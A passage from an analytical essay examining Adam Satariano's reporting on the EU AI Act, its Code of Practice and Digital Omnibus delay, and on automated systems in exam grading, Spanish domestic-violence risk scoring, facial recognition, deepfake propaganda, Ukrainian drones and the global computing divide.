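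O has been only partly consistent. He told the inquiry that he regretted the delay to the rules on high-risk systems, especially for children, although his new company, which sells educational AI to parents, would benefit from it. That fits his view that the law should regulate uses. Yet in 2022, as a minister, he had said in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from America's. He also got dates wrong. Parliament adopted duties for general-purpose AI models in June 2023, and that same month O helped to organise an open letter against its text, signed by 150 companies. He also told the inquiry that developers above the computing threshold must request authorisation, but the AI Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

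### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states the duties for general-purpose AI models in broad terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice to explain how companies could meet them. Satariano reported its publication on 10 July 2025 in *European Union Unveils Rules for Powerful A.I. Systems*.

The code has three chapters. Under the first, on transparency, a company fills in a standard form describing its model, how it was trained and how much energy it used. The copyright chapter commits signatories to respect signals that bar web crawlers, not to bypass paywalls, and to handle complaints from rights holders. The third applies only to models with systemic risk, whose developers must analyse four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They must also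 set an acceptable level of risk in advance and usually bring in outside evaluators.

In the extract OODA Loop published under the article's title, Satariano described the rules as voluntary at first and enforceable from August 2026. This conflates the code of practice with the law. The code remains voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The AI Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

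CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told the newspaper that the code imposed a disproportionate burden, according to Slashdot's *New EU Regulations Require Transparency, Copyright Protection From Powerful AI Systems* (2025). Satariano also reported the opposite charge, that regulators had watered the rules down to win industry support. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups had claimed large technology companies enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting, and that the Commission denied this.

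The second complaint has some merit. Model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and a late draft made it optional to assess large-scale discrimination, which an earlier draft had required. The burden is harder to judge from outside, but most leading companies accepted it. Satariano could not yet say who would sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral later did. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

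### The Digital Omnibus

Satariano reported in July 2025 that European business groups wanted the AI Act delayed. A week earlier, dozens of companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman had replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause."

Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 tied the rules for these systems to the availability of technical standards, which were badly late, and set final dates when the rules would apply even without them. Companies had a fair argument for delay, because without standards they could not know exactly what testing or documentation would satisfy the law. The package also proposed separate changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Critics accused the Commission of a "massive rollback" of digital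 protections (Rankin, 2025, *European Commission accused of 'massive rollback' of digital protections*). CCIA wanted more, including a higher computing threshold for systemic risk, according to Al Jazeera's *EU moves to ease AI, privacy rules amid pressure from Big Tech* (2025).

Lawmakers replaced the conditional delay with fixed dates. Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*), and the Council of the EU approved it on 29 June. The new law entered into force in July. It also bans AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

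| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine their developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The industry's victory was therefore partial. The duties on model developers, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, were not delayed, and on 31 July 2026 the Commission presented a team of 38 to enforce the rules on AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The delay mostly helps companies that make or use high-risk systems. People assessed by these systems for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for the law's protection.

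Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). She is right that the underlying duties are largely unchanged, but the extra time also gives lobbyists another chance to change them. The Commission is still regulating technology, however. In one speech, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, both praised the savings from cutting red tape and announced a new law to protect children online (Scott, 2026, *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore*).

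### The Brussels effect and the missing features

When Parliament voted in 2023, Satariano called the act "a potential model for policymakers around the world" in The New York Times. That phrase reflects the Brussels effect, a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. A company that wants to sell in the EU must follow its rules, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. This happens only when the EU market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions is too expensive. Governments elsewhere may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already obey them.

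In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, along with a function for controlling an iPhone from a Mac. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, saying that the law's requirement to let rival products work with its own could endanger privacy and security. The Commission replied that companies covered by the law were welcome to offer their services if they followed its rules. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, called Apple's decision a "stunning" admission that the features would disable competition.

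The GDPR held up Meta's AI plans in Europe. After the Irish regulator asked it to wait, Meta postponed training AI on Europeans' public posts and delayed its chatbot there. In July it said it would withhold from Europe its upcoming models that could process images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

Many of the features came later. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU in the spring of 2025, and live translation through AirPods, which Apple had also delayed, followed that December, when users in the EU still could not control an iPhone from a Mac. Meta launched a text-only version of its chatbot in March 2025 and began training on European posts in May, but it excluded European developers from the licence for its Llama 4 models that year.

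Both companies blamed other laws, so none of this shows that the AI Act drove products away. It does suggest a limit to the Brussels effect, because software makers can switch a feature off by country and delay a European release instead of changing the product worldwide. The effect should be stronger for model training, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe just to satisfy the rules on copyright or safety testing.

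Other governments have less reason to copy the AI Act when the EU is postponing it. In *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI*, Jahangir (2025) described the Omnibus as a retreat from rules long seen as global benchmarks.

### American pressure and European dependence

The Verge attributed the Omnibus to "intense pressure from industry and the US government", as quoted in *Europe Scaling Back GDPR and AI Laws* (Tsai, 2025). US officials applied this pressure openly. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the US commerce secretary linked lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. In December, the State Department barred Breton from the United States over his part in regulating online speech.

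It is unclear how much American pressure changed the AI Act. European companies had themselves demanded a delay, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had urged the EU to cut red tape in an influential 2024 report, before Trump returned to office. Satariano's July 2025 article described a debate in Brussels about how to regulate a technology that leaders considered crucial to competing with the United States and China. The record supports giving Europeans more of the responsibility for the retreat.

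Pressure from Washington has also strengthened the fear of dependence that Mensch voiced in the 2024 profile. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. O told the French inquiry that the American government could "turn off the light" tomorrow. The rapporteur put Europe's dependence on foreign cloud services at 80 percent.

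O thought money was a bigger obstacle than regulation. He said European start-ups can raise their first €10 million or €20 million at home but must usually turn to American or Middle Eastern investors to grow. Mistral's own backers included Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce. Mensch, too, had tempered his language by May 2026. He told the same inquiry that Europe obviously could not compete without outside suppliers, according to the Assemblée nationale transcript. He now wanted Europe to bargain harder with them and to export more of its own technology.

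## AI in public services, propaganda and war

Satariano has also reported on what happens when governments, shops and armies use automated systems. The AI Act classes some of these uses as high-risk, requires only a label for others and does not cover weapons. It also does not apply in Britain, where several of the cases took place.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Universities still needed grades for A-levels, the exams pupils in England take at about 18. The exam regulator, Ofqual, built a statistical model to produce them. The New York Times' *British Grading Debacle Shows Pitfalls of Automating Government* (2020), which academic bibliographies credit to Satariano, begins with Sam Sharpe-Roe, a London pupil whose teachers had given him three A's and a B. The model lowered all four grades, and he lost his university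 place.

Ofqual asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. Schools had had no chance to agree on a common standard, and *How Ofqual Standardises Grades* warned that some would be more generous than others. For larger classes, the model therefore used only the teachers' rankings. It started from the spread of grades the school had achieved in the subject in recent years, shifted that spread up or down if this year's pupils had better or worse earlier exam results than their predecessors, and assigned grades in rank order. A final adjustment kept national results close to those of previous years.

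In a class of 20 at a school where 10 percent of past pupils got a B, 40 percent got a C and the rest did worse, the model would assign two B's, eight C's and ten lower grades. A pupil whose teachers ranked her first and expected her to get an A*, the top grade, would get a B.

Now suppose her class did well in earlier exams. Nationally, 10 percent of pupils with such results would get an A, compared with 5 percent of pupils with her predecessors' results. The model adds this 5-point difference to the school's past share of A's, which was zero. That creates one A, which she gets, but she still can't get an A* because the ranking shows only that she is ahead of her classmates, not by how much.

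Very small classes had too little past data for the model, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which were usually higher. Private schools benefited because they have more small classes, according to the Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*.

*Short Cuts* in the London Review of Books recounts that, in the results released on 13 August, the model had lowered 39 percent of the grades teachers had given. The New York Times wrote that nearly 40 percent of students had their grades lowered, but the figure is a share of grades, not students. Most pupils take three subjects, so the share with at least one lowered grade was probably higher. The article also said that the model used mock exam results, but the education secretary had instead offered these as a ground for appeal the day before the grades came out.

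After teenagers protested in Westminster, the government gave in on 17 August and let pupils have the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", as quoted in the New Statesman's *The lesson to learn from exams failure* (2020).

However, the model had done roughly what ministers wanted. *Can algorithms ever make the grade?* (Jones and Safak, 2020) cites an Ofqual adviser who said that the government had told the regulator to control grade inflation. Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data and expected it to match about 60 percent of real exam grades. Ordinary examiners agree with a senior examiner's grade about as often, so the better objection is that the model's errors fell most heavily on strong pupils at schools with weak records.

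European privacy law, which still applied in Britain at the time, restricts important decisions made solely by machines. Ofqual argued that people reviewed the process, and the British data regulator accepted this. Norway's regulator was stricter with a similar model for the International Baccalaureate and announced that it intended to order corrected grades.

Under the AI Act, software that evaluates students is high-risk, but the Act's definition of AI may exclude simple statistical models like Ofqual's. England relied on teachers' judgment when it cancelled exams again in 2021.

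### Scoring the risk of domestic violence

In *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (July 2024), Satariano and Toll Pifarré investigated VioGén, an algorithm that police in most of Spain have used since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner, an officer interviews her, checks other evidence and answers 35 questions. These include whether the man used a weapon, whether the violence has escalated in the past six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. Some answers, such as those that indicate jealousy or suicidal behaviour, carry more weight.

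The software then gives one of five risk scores, from negligible to extreme. Officers may overrule the score but accept it about 95 percent of the time. Women with low scores mostly get follow-up calls, while those with higher scores get patrols and, at the extreme level, round-the-clock protection.

Lobna Hemid got a low score in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a shoe rack. He killed her seven weeks later. She had won a restraining order, which he ignored. Her brother-in-law said her lawyer had told him the police would do nothing because of the score. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and her family won a case against the state in 2020.

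The Interior Ministry counted 247 women killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment, but refused to release their scores. The reporters found scores for 98 murdered women in reports from a judicial agency, and 55 of those scores were low or negligible, according to the full text in The Star (2024).

That number is shocking, but the system does seem to find some of the women in most danger. About 83 percent of active cases have a low or negligible score, so if the scores carried no information, roughly 81 of the 98 deaths would have been in that group. The comparison is rough because the caseload figure is from 2024 and the deaths are from earlier years. But most women get a low score, which brings little protection.

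Officials replied that homicide is too rare to predict well. Of 814,000 women in the system since 2007, 0.03 percent had been killed. Some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and some involved a different partner. The ministry also said that repeat attacks had fallen from 40 percent of cases to 15 percent. The Star's text credits the system with reducing repeat attacks, but the evidence comes from the government, and the ministry has refused an outside audit. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville, said that VioGén's effectiveness remained unclear.

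The police have a stronger argument. A commander in Seville said about 20 new cases arrived every day and he could not protect everyone. Officers have to set priorities somehow, and before VioGén they relied on their own experience. But the score depends on what the victim tells them. One victim, Luz, repeatedly got low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to give full answers to officers she knew. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her score rose to extreme.

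Under the AI Act, software that helps police assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim is high-risk, though the act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems already in use. The people overseeing such software must be able to avoid relying on it too much. Overreliance is a reasonable worry when officers accept 95 percent of scores. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences decisions, suggested that people state their own decision before seeing the software's.

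The act would not force Spain to allow an independent audit, though, and the EU register lists police systems in a section closed to the public. It is also unclear whether VioGén, a weighted questionnaire, counts as AI. Spain was considering adding AI to it, which would remove the doubt.

The deaths have continued. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* described a woman who died when her home burned three weeks after she sought help. Police arrested her former partner.

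### Facial recognition in streets and shops

British police use cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had done this unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Police forces rewrote their policies and kept using the cameras. They say the cameras find wanted people and the software quickly deletes everyone else's face. Critics say the police are checking the identity of thousands of people they do not suspect of anything. Britain has no specific law on the practice, and the government opened a consultation on one in December 2025. In the EU, police may use live facial recognition only for the narrow purposes agreed in 2023.

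British shops use the same technology with less public oversight. *Barred From Grocery Stores by Facial Recognition* (Satariano and Hill, June 2023) reports on Facewatch, a British company that charged shops as little as £250 a month. The article opens with Simon Mackenzie, a security officer who had just chased three people stealing laundry soap. He saved their faces from the security footage and uploaded them. If one of them entered another nearby shop that used Facewatch, staff would get an alert and could watch the person or ask them to leave.

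Shops want this because police often do little about petty theft. But a shop can add someone to the list without a trial, and a private company handles complaints. Big Brother Watch's *Orwellian facial recognition technology being used across stores in the UK* (2023) highlighted a Bristol woman from the article whom Facewatch had wrongly flagged while she was buying milk. *Supermarket chain under fire over its use of 'Orwellian' facial recognition technology* (Hearing, 2022) describes how the campaign group had already attacked the Southern Co-op over "secret watch-lists".

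The system has spread since then. Carroll (2026) reported in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* that Facewatch sent more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026 and claimed 99.98 percent accuracy. If that means 99.98 percent of alerts are correct, about ten people a month are falsely accused. If the figure applies to all scanned faces, a million visits would produce 200 errors. Security staff asked Ian Clayton, 67, to leave a Home Bargains store after he was wrongly identified.

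The AI Act's limits on live facial recognition apply to police. A shop's system would count as high-risk, but EU privacy law is the bigger obstacle. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning customers' faces to find people courts had barred from its stores.

Clearview AI, which Hill exposed in January 2020, went much further than a watchlist. It copied billions of photos from websites so that police could search for almost anyone by face. Clearview says the photos are public and its service helps solve serious crimes, including child abuse. European regulators object that it never asked the people in the photos for permission. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

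Clearview argues that European privacy law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU, and regulators have struggled to collect their fines. A British tribunal accepted a related argument in 2023 and overturned a £7.5 million fine, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025. The AI Act's ban on building databases like Clearview's, in force since February 2025, makes the law clearer but no easier to enforce against a company in New York.

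### Fake news presenters

In February 2023 Satariano and Paul Mozur reported on two videos from a fake outlet called "Wolf News". One fictitious presenter criticised America's failure to stop gun violence, and another praised China's diplomacy. The New York Times' *The People Onscreen Are Fake. The Disinformation Is Real* (2023) called the videos the first known case of a state-aligned campaign using deepfake video to create fictitious people. The Globe Post (2023) reproduced a post in which Satariano credited Mozur as co-author.

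Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, made the discovery. Its researchers first assumed that the presenters were paid actors. A reverse image search then turned up the same faces in unrelated advertisements in several languages, including one for freight services in which the man introduced himself as an avatar. The researchers found both faces on the website of Synthesia, a London company, where customers could choose them as "Anna" and "Jason". According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, subscriptions started at $30 a month.

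Synthesia banned political content in its terms and suspended the accounts. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, said it was very hard to tell that such a video was misinformation. Yet the company promised on its website to screen all content before releasing it to clients.

The propaganda network had found a cheap way to make bad videos, but Graphika found that none of them had more than 300 views. The article said near the end that few people had seen them, but it did not give the number. Earlier, it had mentioned experts' fears that deepfakes could set off unrest or a political scandal, and wrongly declared that "those predictions have now become reality."

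DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) shows that newer image generators can put an invented person in front of a believable background, which older ones often failed to do. But propaganda hasn't necessarily improved as a result. Withers, in *you are being lied to*, quotes the journalist Kevin Collier on a later Graphika study, which found that established state campaigns were still mostly producing low-quality "slop", including unconvincing synthetic reporters.

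The AI Act does not ban such videos, and its requirement to label deepfakes has applied only since August 2026. Anonymous propaganda accounts have no reason to comply, though advertisers may. China's own rules also require labels on deepfakes, which its government has called a danger to national security.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Mozur and Satariano's "A.I. Begins Ushering In an Age of Killer Robots" appeared in July 2024. Mozur reported from Ukraine and Satariano from London. They interviewed more than a dozen entrepreneurs, engineers and military units, and verified videos of drones striking Russian targets.

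The headline claimed more than the evidence supported. In the full text published by the NZ Herald, a pilot still chose the target. Software then guided the drone through the final approach, which helped when Russian jamming cut the radio link. Some machine guns could track people automatically, but a person had to press a button to fire. The makers said that removing this step would be easy, so the human decision depended more on policy than on technical limits.

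An executive selling one company's system said it had gone further, identifying targets from a reconnaissance drone and sending other drones to attack them. Ukrainian soldiers worried that malfunctioning drones could hit their own side, but Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, wanted "maximum automation". Ukraine was short of soldiers, and he said it had to win first.

A more serious claim emerged in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that around mid-2024 ten drones had searched for and killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar without any human decision to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine has not confirmed this and that its official policy prohibits using AI for the final stage of an attack. If he is right, the article's statement that drones still needed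 a pilot to lock on to a target was already out of date, or nearly so.

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so any limits have to come from international law. Austria's chief negotiator, Alexander Kmentt, told the reporters that geopolitics made a ban impossible, though he still wanted rules. Later talks have supported his pessimism. When the 128 members of a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the talks ended with minimal consensus, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

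Decisions there require consensus. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* said that Britain, Israel and Japan also resisted binding rules.

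Experts will report back in 2028. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted it. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) noted that the eventual rules could be binding or optional. The Swiss description is generous, because countries have agreed to write rules but have not agreed to make them binding.

### The global gap in computing power

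In June 2025 Satariano and Mozur wrote about the computers behind AI in *The Global A.I. Divide*. They contrasted a $60 billion OpenAI project in Texas, bigger than Central Park and with its own gas plant, with a converted room at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. There Nicolás Wolovick, a computer science professor, ran one of the country's most advanced AI computing facilities on ageing chips. His best students regularly left for the United States or Europe.

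The article reported that only 32 countries, about 16 percent of the world's total, had large AI data centers. The number came from Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu at Oxford University. Companies often keep such information secret, so the researchers looked through the customer websites of nine large cloud providers to see where each offered AI chips at the end of 2024. Three of the providers were American, three Chinese and three European. American companies ran 87 of the AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to the article's full text in the NZ Herald.

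This method measures what customers can rent from nine companies. It misses other cloud providers, government supercomputers and data centers that companies build for themselves. The data would exclude both examples in the article's opening contrast, because the Texas site was unfinished and belonged to none of the nine, and Wolovick's machines belonged to a university. The claim that more than 150 countries "have nothing" is therefore too strong.

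Counting countries also doesn't show how many data centers each one has, since a hub can contain one or several, and a country with one hub counts the same as a country with dozens. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) repeats the figure of 32 but adds a more useful one, that Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It also reports that about 75 percent of the data center capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

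People can also rent computing power in other countries. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, did this, and its staff packed their work into the morning, when most American programmers were asleep and connections were faster. Renting narrows the gap, but it costs money and leaves companies exposed to foreign laws and export controls. Europeans worry about this dependence too.

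The AI Act regulates the models that developers train on such machines but does nothing to make the machines more widely available, which depends on public money and access to chips. India now subsidises access to about 18,000 AI chips for start-ups and researchers, according to Brookings. Cassava, a company founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire, planned five data centers across Africa for $500 million and expected them to meet only 10 to 20 percent of the region's demand.
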